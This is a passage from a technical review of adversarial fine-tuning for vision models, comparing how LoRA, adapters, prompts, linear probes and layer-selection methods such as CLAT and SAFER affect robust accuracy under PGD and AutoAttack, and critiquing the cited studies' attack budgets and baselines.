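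R-Adapt⁺ also does worse against PGD (53.5%) than against APGD-CE (57.2%), although APGD-CE, AutoAttack's version of PGD, should normally be the stronger attack. Every measured score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest one is the most informative. At 4/255, the lowest scores are 53.5% for R-Adapt⁺ and 52.8% for FARE, which reduces R-Adapt⁺'s lead from 4.4 points to 0.7. The version without training has at most 39.2%, well below TeCoA's 48.2%, although it is slightly ahead in the headline figures.

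In the tests of training length, R-Adapt⁺ is listed with a robust accuracy of 89.4% on Caltech256 after 15 rounds of training, which looks impossible at first sight. Standard CLIP's clean accuracy on that dataset is 88.1%, and that of R-Adapt⁺ after 10 rounds is 87.3%. A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its own clean accuracy, so the extra training would have to have raised clean accuracy above standard CLIP's.

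Stronger attacks may also do better, because the blur weakens high-frequency noise but leaves low-frequency patterns almost intact, and an attacker who knows the filter can concentrate the perturbation in those patterns. It is unknown how much this would lower R-Adapt's scores.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) independently tested TeCoA and FARE at 1/255 on 16 datasets with a ten-step C&W attack and found FARE less robust than TeCoA. Nie and colleagues report the opposite order under C&W at 1/255, with 54.6% for FARE and 48.7% for TeCoA. The two studies may have used versions of the models with different training budgets, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the disagreement makes FARE's 52.8% an unreliable baseline for R-Adapt. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* also supports the idea behind the first-block findings. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning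 cuts the sensitivity of CLIP's image network to pixel changes by orders of magnitude, and argues that this makes the network robust but less expressive.

Nie and colleagues also put R-Adapt⁺ into two larger models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. They attacked each model with a budget of 16/255 to make it misidentify a single object. LLaVA named the right object in 21.3% of captions without a defence, 38.7% with an anchor trained at 4/255, and 85.3% with one trained at 16/255. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 28.7% without a defence to 76.7% with an anchor trained at 4/255, and a larger training budget did not help. Both undefended models still answered correctly more than a fifth of the time, even though the attack budget was four times the usual maximum, so these scores are also loose upper bounds on robustness.

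The weak attacks cast more doubt on how robust R-Adapt is than on which layers of CLIP make it robust. The Fourier analysis and the similarity scores don't depend on an attack, and they show that fine-tuning changed the first two stages a great deal, in a direction that should improve robustness. The 55.0% and 80.7% from the module swaps do depend on APGD, and a stronger attack might reveal a contribution from deeper layers. The experiments on convolutional networks used PGD with 200 steps and also point to the early layers.

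### Updating only the layers with the highest scores

Another family of methods scores every layer, updates the few with the highest or lowest scores and freezes the rest. An early example is RiFT, from *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023), which starts from an adversarially trained network. For each module, RiFT measures how much the loss under attack can rise when an adversary changes that module's weights. It treats the module with the smallest rise as redundant and fine-tunes it on clean images to recover clean accuracy.

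Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, do the opposite and update the layers that seem most responsible for fragility. Their score compares how far an attack moves the features after layer i with how far it moved them after the layer before:

W(i) = (1/Nᵢ) · average over x of [ max over δ of ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂ ]

C(i) = W(i) / W(i − 1)

Fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i, and Nᵢ is the number of values in it. A layer's criticality is its W divided by the W of the layer before it, so if W is 0.02 after one layer and 0.05 after the next, the second layer has a criticality of 2.5. One PGD attack on the whole network gives the scores of all layers. CLAT picks about 5% of the layers, trains them to reduce the feature movement while keeping clean accuracy, and chooses again every ten epochs.

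The score has the same scale problem as a Lipschitz constant, because rescaling one layer and compensating in the next changes the criticality of both without changing any prediction. The first layer has no predecessor, so its criticality is W(1), which is on a different scale from the other layers' ratios. This is awkward because Siddiqui and Breuel found the first layer to be the most important.

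Gopal and colleagues found that CLAT had no consistent trend towards choosing early or late layers. In ResNet-18 it first picked layer 11, beyond the seven layers after which Siddiqui and Breuel's gains had flattened, and later switched to layer 4. In ResNet-50 it started with layers 34, 41 and 48. These choices are compatible with Siddiqui and Breuel's result because CLAT normally starts after at least 50 epochs of adversarial training of the whole network. By then the early layers have already changed, and only fine adjustment remains.

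From that starting point, CLAT gives modest gains. On CIFAR-10, it beat continued training of all layers by 1.3 to 3.3 points, depending on the network, under AutoAttack at a budget of about 8/255. The evidence that the chosen layers matter is weaker than these gains suggest, as the scores for three networks show.

| Layers updated (robust accuracy under AutoAttack) | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
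|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, ordinary adversarial training | 47.56% | 46.22% | 40.48% |
| The most critical layers | 49.91% | 49.45% | 42.86% |
| The least critical layers | 48.81% | 47.10% | 40.91% |
| Randomly chosen layers | 39.81% | 40.29% | 33.50% |

If criticality measured a layer's importance, randomly chosen layers should score between the most and least critical ones. Instead, they scored 7 to 9 points below the least critical. Something other than the ranking must separate the random runs from the rest, so the gap of 1.1 to 2.4 points between the most and least critical layers is a better measure of the ranking's value.

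CLAT does not carry over to vision transformers. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reports that it lowered the PGD accuracy of a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, from 48.10% to 46.29%. The paper attributes this to the transformer's mix of layer types, whose outputs are hard to compare. SAFER therefore scores layers by sharpness, the amount by which the loss under attack can rise when a layer's weights shift slightly. To a first approximation, this is proportional to the length of the layer's gradient. SAFER updates the sharpest 5% of layers with an optimiser that looks for weights where small shifts do little damage. It also starts from a robust model, after fewer than ten epochs of clean training and 50 epochs of adversarial training of all layers. The layers it favours are again not the first ones. In DeiT-Ti they were layers 11 and 10 of 36.

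SAFER's gains depend heavily on the attack. Compared with full adversarial training using the same kind of optimiser, SAFER raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ViT-B from 53.63% to 71.95% under PGD-20, but only from 51.84% to 53.51% under AutoAttack. For DeiT-Ti, the gains were 14.1 and 5.0 points respectively. Ordinary adversarial training leaves a much smaller gap between the two attacks, so most of SAFER's improvement under PGD is probably resistance to that particular attack. The supplement to *SAFER* (2025) shows that extending PGD to 100 steps hardly changes the scores, so the gap is not caused by using too few steps. It also reports 24.79% for the DeiT-Ti baseline under FAB alone, far below the baseline's AutoAttack score of 45.12%. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so either the two tests used different settings or one of the scores is wrong.

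In the only experiment in this family that starts from standard models, Gopal and colleagues ran CLAT on networks with PyTorch's clean pretrained weights. The table compares their CIFAR-10 scores under attack with those of the same architectures after adversarial training.

| Network | Adversarial training of all layers | CLAT after adversarial training | CLAT after clean pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
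| DenseNet-121 | 58.15% | 60.60% | 39.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.35% | 59.54% | 35.67% |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.40% | 57.11% | 40.1% |
| VGG-19 | 50.35% | 52.54% | 32.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.63% | 55.37% | 34.45% |

Starting from a cleanly pretrained network lowered CLAT's robust accuracy by 17 to 24 points, to 33–40%. That is still far above chance, and clean accuracy stayed between 75% and 82%, so updating a few layers at a time did repair part of the damage. More of each network was updated than the 5% figure would suggest, because CLAT changes its selection of layers during training. In a typical 30-epoch run on ResNet-50, it updated seven different layers, but never more than three at once.

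## How much robust accuracy do LoRA, adapters and prompts lose on a non-robust backbone?

Two groups independently found that, on CIFAR-10, adversarially training LoRA on a non-robust backbone gives 3 to 5 points less robust accuracy than adversarially training every weight. Adapters, prompts and bias-only training lose 17 to 21 points when the backbone comes from ordinary ImageNet training. On Caltech256, which has far fewer images per class, all of these methods do badly, though training failures explain part of that. If the backbone is already robust, most of the loss disappears.

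### Six methods on the same backbones

Hua and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They used a ViT-B and a Swin-B, a transformer of similar size that computes attention within local windows. They tested two versions of each, one pretrained on ordinary ImageNet images and one on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255. They also used a non-robust ViT-B from CLIP. They ran adversarial fine-tuning on each backbone with a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, then measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at the same budget.

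They compared full fine-tuning with five lightweight methods, all of which also train a new output layer:

- LoRA at rank 16 on the query and value matrices;
- adapters after each feedforward step;
- bias terms only;
- ten new prompts at every layer;
- a linear probe, which trains nothing else.

The table gives clean and robust accuracy for the ViT-B, from the supplement by Hua and colleagues.

| Method (clean / robust) | Standard backbone, CIFAR-10 | Standard backbone, Caltech256 | Robust backbone, CIFAR-10 | Robust backbone, Caltech256 |
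|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.91% / 50.45% | 52.82% / 25.91% | 89.32% / 51.62% | 71.01% / 36.68% |
| LoRA | 82.42% / 47.68% | 1.01% / 1.07% | 90.03% / 56.28% | 75.22% / 45.16% |
| Adapters | 64.19% / 29.13% | 46.24% / 10.94% | 88.17% / 52.63% | 78.11% / 46.51% |
| Bias terms | 56.30% / 31.19% | 41.07% / 16.07% | 88.29% / 52.94% | 77.09% / 47.19% |
| Prompts | 68.61% / 31.4% | 36.94% / 9.89% | 88.64% / 54.25% | 75.54% / 46.79% |
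| Linear probe | 52.99% / 0.21% | 53.80% / 0.50% | 84.42% / 35.81% | 79.35% / 48.22% |

On the standard backbone, LoRA comes within three points of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other lightweight methods are far behind. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this. The adapters have about 1.77 million, three times LoRA's 0.59 million, yet score 18.6 points lower. The prompts have only 0.09 million and do slightly better than the adapters. Unlike the other methods, LoRA changes how the attention layers compute their weights and values, which may explain its advantage, but Hua and colleagues ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

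Results on Swin-B were similar. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning reached 51.79% robust accuracy, LoRA 47.67%, and adapters, bias terms and prompts 33% to 35%. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning reached 34.77%, while prompts, the best lightweight method, reached 18.36%. No lightweight method exceeded 20% on Caltech256 with any non-robust backbone.

The CLIP backbone was pretrained on LAION-2B, a much larger dataset than ImageNet, but this did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. Under attack, full fine-tuning from CLIP reached 45.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 5.29% on Caltech256, while LoRA reached 41.01% and 4.86%.

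### Some of the failures are training failures

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained probes reached robust accuracies of 0.21% on the standard ViT-B, 0.00% on CLIP and 1.62% on the standard Swin-B. In all three cases, the same output layer could score 10% by giving every image the same label, so these scores don't show the highest robust accuracy possible with the frozen features.

The less robust setting can have the lower training loss. Cross-entropy loss is 2.30 per image when a probe gives all ten classes equal probability, but it can be as low as 0.69 when the probe answers wrongly with the true class a close second. A probe can therefore lower its loss under attack while getting every attacked image wrong.

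LoRA failed more clearly on Caltech256. With its update BA set to zero, LoRA is a linear probe, so it can represent every solution the probe can. On the standard ViT-B, the probe reached 53.80% clean accuracy and LoRA reached 1.01%. On Swin-B, they reached 25.92% and 0.29%. Optimisation must have moved LoRA away from solutions it could represent.

Starting from CLIP, LoRA scored exactly 4.86% on both clean and attacked images, which is what a network that always gives the same answer would score. A constant answer can score that high because the test set is unbalanced. Hua and colleagues used 60 images of every class for training and validation and left the rest for testing, so the largest classes dominate.

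The learning rate may be the cause. For LoRA, Hua and colleagues tried four base rates from 0.05 to 0.001 and chose the lowest for Caltech256. When they later searched lower rates for a different output-layer initialisation, they chose 0.0001. They list one rate per method and dataset, not per backbone, so the rate may suit a robust backbone better than a standard one.

Ngnawé and colleagues saw a similar collapse to near-guessing in full fine-tuning of ordinary models, with nothing frozen. LoRA's 1% on Caltech256 therefore shows that this recipe failed on that dataset, but it is little evidence of what LoRA could reach. The ViT-B results for adapters, bias terms and prompts are harder to dismiss as failed training. These methods partly learned the task, with clean accuracy of 37% to 46%, but their robust accuracy was still 10 to 16 points below that of full fine-tuning.

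### The same methods on a robust backbone

Robust pretraining reverses the ranking on ViT-B. LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10, and every lightweight method beat it by at least 8 points on Caltech256, where the linear probe did best. The results on Swin-B were more mixed. Full fine-tuning still won on CIFAR-10, with 59.12% against 57.38% for prompts, the best lightweight method. Averaged over both datasets, LoRA was half a point behind full fine-tuning, while adapters, bias terms and prompts were slightly ahead.

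Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust backbones on clean images only, to measure how much robustness each method inherits from the backbone. On Caltech256, the linear probe kept 32.72% accuracy under attack on ViT-B, and no other method kept more than 10%. On Swin-B, the probe kept 47.10% and full fine-tuning 0.16%. Training on clean images quickly destroys the robustness of any weights it changes, and a linear probe changes only the output layer. Adversarial training then has to restore the robustness that the other methods lose. With Swin-B on Caltech256, it supplied more than 99% of the final robust accuracy for full fine-tuning and about 13% for the probe.

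Hua and colleagues propose a two-stage recipe called Robust Linear Initialization. It first adversarially trains only the output layer on the frozen robust features, then uses that layer as the starting point for full fine-tuning, LoRA or another method. Averaged over five datasets on Swin-B, it raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44. Full fine-tuning from this starting point gave the best results. Since full fine-tuning can reach any network that LoRA can, it earlier did worse than lightweight methods at least partly because of how training began.

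The recipe has little to offer a non-robust backbone, where the first stage would produce an output layer with almost no robust accuracy.

### A second study with a smaller gap

Yuan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They started from ordinarily pretrained ImageNet models and adversarially trained them for 40 epochs with a ten-step PGD attack. Their method, FullLoRA, adds a trainable normalisation to each LoRA module and also puts modules on the patch embedding and the output layer. They report robustness comparable to full fine-tuning with about 5% of the trainable parameters. The table shows their ViT-B results, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

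| Dataset | Clean, LoRA | Clean, full fine-tuning | Robust, LoRA | Robust, FullLoRA | Robust, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.11% | 82.83% | 45.13% | 46.97% | 48.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.91% | 61.02% | 22.53% | 25.80% | 27.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 45.12% | 44.79% | 18.42% | 20.80% | 22.07% |
| Imagenette | 94.00% | 93.40% | 60.00% | 64.02% | 67.60% |
| ImageNet | 73.84% | 73.82% | 42.32% | 45.17% | 47.39% |

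LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 3.1 to 7.6 points and FullLoRA by 1.3 to 3.6. The gaps are largest on Imagenette but also least certain, because its test set has only 500 images, so the 7.6-point gap amounts to 38 images.

Training only a very small part of the model did much worse. On CIFAR-10, training only the patch embedding gave 15.13% under AutoAttack, and training only the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers gave 20.97%. Clean accuracy fell to 41.14% and 35.64%, respectively. The patch-embedding score is far below the 55.0% that Nie and colleagues got by swapping a robust embedding into CLIP, so training the embedding alone may not find one as good. The comparison is loose because the datasets and budgets differ and Yuan's embedding is much smaller, with about 0.04 million parameters, which is consistent with patches 4 pixels wide.

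Training more parameters did not always improve the result either. UniPELT, which combines several kinds of lightweight module, trained 11.42 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and reached 44.63%, slightly below LoRA, which trained 4.72 million.

The gap is also stable across training methods. Yuan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with two improved forms of adversarial training, MART and PRM. These methods raised all the scores by up to a point, but LoRA still trailed full fine-tuning by 3.0 points with each, compared with 3.1 originally. FullLoRA trailed by about 1.4 points with each.

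### The ImageNet budget

Yuan and colleagues report a perturbation budget of 8/255 for all their attacks, which is hard to believe for ImageNet, where most work uses 4/255. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning, calls 4/255 a standard choice in robustness benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues used it for their robust ImageNet backbones.

The scores also look too high for a budget of 8/255. Full fine-tuning kept 47.39% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with 22.07% on TinyImageNet, which has 200, and 48.26% on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Fu and colleagues measured 25.46% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 4/255. A ViT-B is a much stronger network, but it would have to nearly double that score at twice the budget. The weights were pretrained on ImageNet itself, which would help, but the simpler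 explanation is that the budget was 4/255.

If so, the ImageNet row isn't comparable with 8/255 results from other papers. The ranking of the three methods is unaffected as long as they were all tested with the same attack.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hua and colleagues conclude that lightweight adversarial training cannot make a non-robust model sufficiently robust, while Yuan and colleagues conclude that it nearly can. But their CIFAR-10 results for LoRA are almost the same. Both robust scores in the next table come from PGD at 8/255, with 10 steps for Hua and 20 for Yuan.

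| Backbone and study | Clean, LoRA | Clean, full fine-tuning | Robust, LoRA | Robust, full fine-tuning | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, Hua and colleagues | 82.42% | 87.91% | 47.68% | 50.45% | 2.8 points |
| ViT-B, Yuan and colleagues | 84.11% | 82.83% | 49.96% | 52.85% | 2.9 points |
| Swin-B, Hua and colleagues | 80.55% | 87.54% | 47.67% | 51.79% | 4.1 points |
| Swin-B, Yuan and colleagues | 80.94% | 81.29% | 46.50% | 50.99% | 4.5 points |

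The agreement is closer than the recipes would suggest.

| Setting | Hua and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices with LoRA | Query and value | Query, key, value and both feedforward matrices |
| Rank | 16 | 32 |
| LoRA parameters in a ViT-B | 0.59 million | 4.72 million |
| Learning rate for LoRA on CIFAR-10 | 0.01, scaled by batch size | 5 |
| Learning rate for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 0.0005, scaled by batch size | 0.1 |
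| Epochs on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps in the training attack | 7 | 10 |

Yuan's LoRA has eight times as many parameters as Hua's and was trained for twice as many epochs, yet the gap to full fine-tuning is the same. On CIFAR-10, rank and placement therefore can't explain the difference in tone between the two papers. The learning rates aren't directly comparable. They differ by a factor of 200 even for full fine-tuning, so the two groups probably used different optimisers or conventions.

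Yuan's LoRA baseline may be weaker than it could be because its output layer, which Yuan and colleagues initialise at random, may have been frozen. The baseline's parameter count is 4.72 million on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it leaves out the output layer, which has 76,900 parameters for 100 classes. If the layer was also frozen, LoRA had to adapt the features to a random classifier.

The two studies differ in the datasets and methods they tested. Yuan and colleagues did not test Caltech256, where Hua's methods did worst, or plain adapters and prompts, which did badly for Hua on both datasets. Dataset size alone does not explain the difference, because LoRA reached 60.00% on Imagenette, which has about 13,000 training images, slightly fewer than the 14,649 in Hua's Caltech256 split. But Imagenette has only ten classes, all taken from the ImageNet classes the backbone had already learned,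 while Caltech256 has 257 classes with 57 training images each. With so few images per class and a randomly initialised output layer, a fixed attack at 8/255 may disrupt training before the network has learned to tell the classes apart. Nobody has run Yuan's recipe on Caltech256, or Hua's on Imagenette, to check.

### Does robustness need a broader change than clean accuracy?

On all five datasets in Yuan's ViT-B experiments, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on clean images but did worse under attack. This suggests that a small low-rank update is enough to classify clean images but not to make the network robust.

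The pattern is less general than those five rows suggest. On CIFAR-10, LoRA was 1.6 points behind full fine-tuning on clean images with the smaller ViT-S, and 0.35 points behind with Swin-B. In Hua's experiments, LoRA lost more accuracy on clean images than under attack (5.5 points and 2.8 points respectively on ViT-B). The clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network also depends on how much training favoured robustness, so it is a poor measure of what LoRA can do on a clean task.

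Small changes to the robust ViT-B were enough for clean accuracy when Hua and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean images. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning reached 97.58% clean accuracy, and tuning with LoRA, adapters, bias terms or prompts reached between 97.51% and 97.95%. On Caltech256, those four methods beat full fine-tuning by about 5 to 7 points.

Small changes are also enough for robust accuracy when the backbone is already robust, as the adversarial runs on the same backbones showed. So a broader change seems to be needed to convert a non-robust network into a robust one, but not for robustness itself. This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that retraining only the late layers of a standard network did not make it robust.

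### Is LoRA just at another point of the trade-off?

Adversarially trained networks usually lose some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, and the training recipe affects how much. In Yuan's CIFAR-10 results, LoRA has 1.3 points more clean accuracy than full fine-tuning and 3.1 points less robust accuracy. A sceptic could say that LoRA has lost nothing, because full fine-tuning with slightly less emphasis on robustness would have reached the same clean and robust accuracy.

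On ImageNet, LoRA and full fine-tuning have almost the same clean accuracy (73.84% and 73.82%), but LoRA is 5.1 points less accurate under attack. On TinyImageNet, their clean accuracies differ by a third of a point, and LoRA's robust accuracy is 3.7 points lower. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is very unlikely to explain gaps this large when clean accuracy is nearly equal.

Hua's results are even less open to the objection. They cover five lightweight methods on three non-robust backbones and two datasets, and full fine-tuning had higher clean and robust accuracy in 28 of the 30 comparisons. In the other two, a linear probe was one point ahead on clean images, and adapters on CLIP had 6.60% robust accuracy against 5.29% for full fine-tuning.

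The objection is stronger for FullLoRA on CIFAR-10, but it works in the opposite direction. FullLoRA's clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher than full fine-tuning's, and its robust accuracy is only 1.3 points lower. Yuan and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning with AGAT, which speeds up adversarial training by dropping some image patches. It reached 87.42% clean accuracy, close to FullLoRA's 87.16%, but only 42.86% under AutoAttack, against FullLoRA's 46.97%. If AGAT's result is typical of full fine-tuning at that clean accuracy, FullLoRA has the better trade-off. It may not be typical, because AGAT gives up some quality for speed.

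Settling this would require training each method at several points on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, for instance by varying the weight β in TRADES. Each run would give one point on a plot of the two accuracies, with robust accuracy always measured by AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. LoRA would have a real deficit if its best robust accuracy were below that of full fine-tuning at every level of clean accuracy.

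Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, made this kind of comparison for models fine-tuned without adversarial training. They fine-tuned a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, on five datasets with seven methods. During training they repeatedly measured clean accuracy and accuracy under a 15-step PGD attack at 1/255. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, then computed the area under the curve through them, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

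On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. Comparing only the final models would miss the more robust checkpoints.

LoRA had a larger area than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets (0.14 against 0.11 on CIFAR-10, for example) and a smaller one on Caltech256 (0.23 against 0.26). Bias-only training did best on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter, a compressed form of adapter, did best on the other three. Bias-only training did poorly in Hua's adversarial experiments on non-robust backbones, so a good trade-off after clean training does not predict a good one after adversarial training. The robustness measured here is also very different from Hua's, because the attack budget is an eighth as large and none of these models were trained on attacked images.

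Li and colleagues back their results with a small mathematical model, which doesn't hold up. A linear classifier starts with equal weights on d weakly informative features, and fine-tuning doubles k of those weights. They derive that each feature must carry a signal of at least

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

for the classifier to reach 99% accuracy. Since this bound falls as k grows, they argue that full fine-tuning lets a model rely on weaker, more fragile features. But when k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes none of the classifier's predictions, so the required signal should not change either. The error comes from treating the second copy of each feature as independent of the first. The measurements don't depend on this model.

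### Few-shot LoRA on CLIP

In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial LoRA with much less data, using 1, 4 or 16 training images per class. They applied rank-2 updates to all the weight matrices of CLIP's image and text networks. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, alternates between updating the attack and updating the LoRA matrices, and the number of attack updates per step sets the strength of the training attack.

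A CLIP ViT-B tuned with 16 images per class and ten attack updates kept 57.56% accuracy on ImageNet under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 2 (presumably 2/255), compared with 5.51% for ordinary LoRA. Clean accuracy fell from 73.41% to 67.00%. On Caltech101, a smaller relative of Caltech256, robust accuracy rose from 31.05% to 91.98% and clean accuracy barely changed. With one image per class, clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped much further, from 70.24% to 42.88%, and robust accuracy reached only 22.38%.

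So a small LoRA update on a non-robust backbone can avoid collapse when data are scarce. Hua's LoRA run on CLIP collapsed on Caltech256 despite having more images per class, but its budget was probably four times as large and its output layer started at random. AdvCLIP-LoRA started with CLIP's text-based classifier, which works before any fine-tuning, so it did not have to learn the classes from scratch while under attack. Either difference could explain why only Hua's run collapsed.

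These robustness scores are probably too high. Ghiasvand and colleagues used PGD and the one-step attack FGSM, but not AutoAttack. On Caltech101, the model scored 94.28% under FGSM with a budget of 10 and 91.98% under PGD with a budget of 2. The FGSM score is higher even though its budget is five times as large, so it clearly overstates robustness.

The training objective, as Ghiasvand and colleagues write it, is also weaker than the usual one because all the images in a batch share one perturbation instead of each getting its own. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where further small updates no longer help, but not that this point is robust. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which gives the attacker a single best choice. Deep networks do not generally have this property.

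The main comparisons do not include full adversarial fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much robust accuracy LoRA loses. They show that a rank-2 update, with the original weights frozen, can add a lot of measured robustness at a small budget.

### Linear probes and full fine-tuning on 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers many more backbones but only one lightweight method, the linear probe. It adapts 40 pretrained backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters, five of them adversarially pretrained, in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and a linear probe trained for 50 epochs. With two loss functions and six datasets, this makes 1,440 training runs, all with a ten-step attack at 4/255. The evaluation uses clean images, common corruptions such as blur and noise, and AutoAttack under three perturbation norms.

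Full fine-tuning was the best approach overall, which agrees with Hua's results on non-robust backbones. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary supervised pretraining gave the best average results across perturbation types, ahead of robust pretraining. So a non-robust backbone is not a lasting disadvantage when every weight can change and training is long enough.

Robust pretraining clearly did better in the two settings that needed less compute. One is the linear probe, which freezes the whole backbone, so the result is unsurprising given Hua's near-zero probe scores on non-robust backbones. The other trains all the weights but stops after 5 epochs, so the advantage there cannot come from frozen weights. A non-robust backbone needs a large change to become robust, and a short training run can limit that change just as freezing can.

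## How high a rank and how many trainable parameters does robustness need?

On CIFAR-10, a rank-8 update comes within about three points of full adversarial fine-tuning, and raising the rank past 32 adds almost nothing. Which layers the update reaches matters more than how many parameters it trains. Theoretical results are mixed, but those implying that robustness needs large changes or many parameters rest on assumptions that a pretrained network does not clearly meet.

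### Raising the rank

Yuan and colleagues trained FullLoRA on their ViT-B at four ranks, with the same CIFAR-10 recipe as in their main comparison.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52% | 45.10% | 7.87 hours |
| FullLoRA, rank 16 | 2.46 million | 85.93% | 45.82% | 8.01 hours |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% | 8.38 hours |
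| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82% | 47.12% | 8.72 hours |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% | 11.17 hours |

Doubling the rank three times, from 8 to 64, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.72, 1.12 and 0.18 points. The last gain is close to the variation between runs. Five runs at rank 32 averaged 46.97% with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the rank-64 score seems to come from a single run.

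The flattening may occur because rank 32 is enough for nearly everything that low-rank updates can do here, or because training fails to use the extra rank. Yuan and colleagues list one learning rate for all FullLoRA runs, which may suit some ranks better than others. The sweep also stops far below 768, where the rank limit on this network's square matrices disappears. It uses CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets where FullLoRA trails full fine-tuning least. A higher rank might help more on Imagenette, where FullLoRA trails by 3.6 points, but there is no sweep on that dataset.

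Lowering the rank saves much more storage than training time. Rank 8 trains about a quarter as many parameters as rank 32 but takes only 6% less time, because every training step still runs the attack through the whole network.

The number of trainable parameters poorly predicts robust accuracy across different methods, as UniPELT's score below LoRA's already showed. Aurora, which builds its updates from a few products of vectors, reached 39.87% with 0.09 million parameters, 5.3 points below ordinary LoRA, which trained about 50 times as many. The gap grew to 8.2 points on Imagenette, so the accuracy lost by using a tiny update depends on the task. Aurora took 11.48 hours to train, longer than full fine-tuning.

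### Reaching the first and last layers

Yuan and colleagues also kept the rank at 32 and varied which parts of the model they updated. They started from ordinary LoRA, then added modules to the output layer, the patch embedding or both, and finally added an extra normalisation layer inside each module.

| Layers with LoRA modules (rank 32) | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
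| Attention and feedforward only | 4.72 million | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| Also the output layer | 4.74 million | 84.36% | 45.59% |
| Also the patch embedding | 4.74 million | 84.21% | 45.67% |
| Also both | 4.77 million | 85.55% | 46.26% |
| Both, with extra normalisation (FullLoRA) | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% |

Adding modules to both outer layers gained 1.13 points with about 0.05 million more parameters, while going from rank 32 to rank 64 gained 0.18 points with about 4.8 million more. The added modules therefore gained about 600 times as much per parameter, though the comparison is a little uneven because the rank sweep used the extra normalisation. FullLoRA at rank 8 also matches ordinary LoRA at rank 32 with about a quarter of the parameters.

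Rank 32 is not a low rank for these two layers, the output layer and the patch embedding. The output layer for ten classes is a 10×768 matrix, so its rank cannot exceed 10, and a rank-32 update can turn it into any matrix of that shape. The update has 24,896 parameters, over three times as many as the matrix itself. If patches are 4 pixels wide, which fits the reported parameter count, the patch embedding takes in 48 values per patch, and a rank-32 update can correct 32 of its 48 input directions. So the gain came from training two small layers almost freely.

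Some of the 0.46-point gain from the output layer may reflect a weak baseline, since ordinary LoRA may have left that layer random. The 0.54-point gain from the patch embedding is more relevant to the frozen features and agrees with the evidence that early layers matter most. Both gains are small next to the 45.13% that LoRA reached without changing either layer.

### What the extra normalisation does

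The normalisation in FullLoRA came from a comparison of weights. Yuan and colleagues trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 once with clean images and once with attacked images, then averaged the absolute values of each kind of parameter in each of the 12 blocks. The largest differences were in the scales and shifts of the layer normalisations before each attention and feedforward step. Ordinary LoRA freezes these. Yuan and colleagues argue that LoRA then has trouble imitating an adversarially trained network, so they put a new trainable normalisation in front of each low-rank update:

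h = Wx + BA · ( α · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β )

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the values in x, and α and β are a trainable scale and shift for each value.

LoRA could already learn most of this formula. Multiplying by α and subtracting the mean are both linear operations, so the matrix A can absorb them. The formula adds only the division by σ(x), which makes the strength of the correction depend on the token, and a constant offset BAβ. Both keep the output within the r directions that B allows, so the module's rank is no higher than LoRA's.

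The extra normalisation raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.68 points and clean accuracy by 1.57. This supports using the module but only weakly supports the explanation for it, because the frozen part of the network, Wx, still receives its input through the old scales and shifts. The module therefore does not undo the difference that Yuan and colleagues measured. A more direct test would unfreeze the original normalisation layers alongside ordinary LoRA, which would add very few parameters, but they did not include that combination. Training those layers alone gave poor robustness, so adjusting their values is not enough to make the correction.

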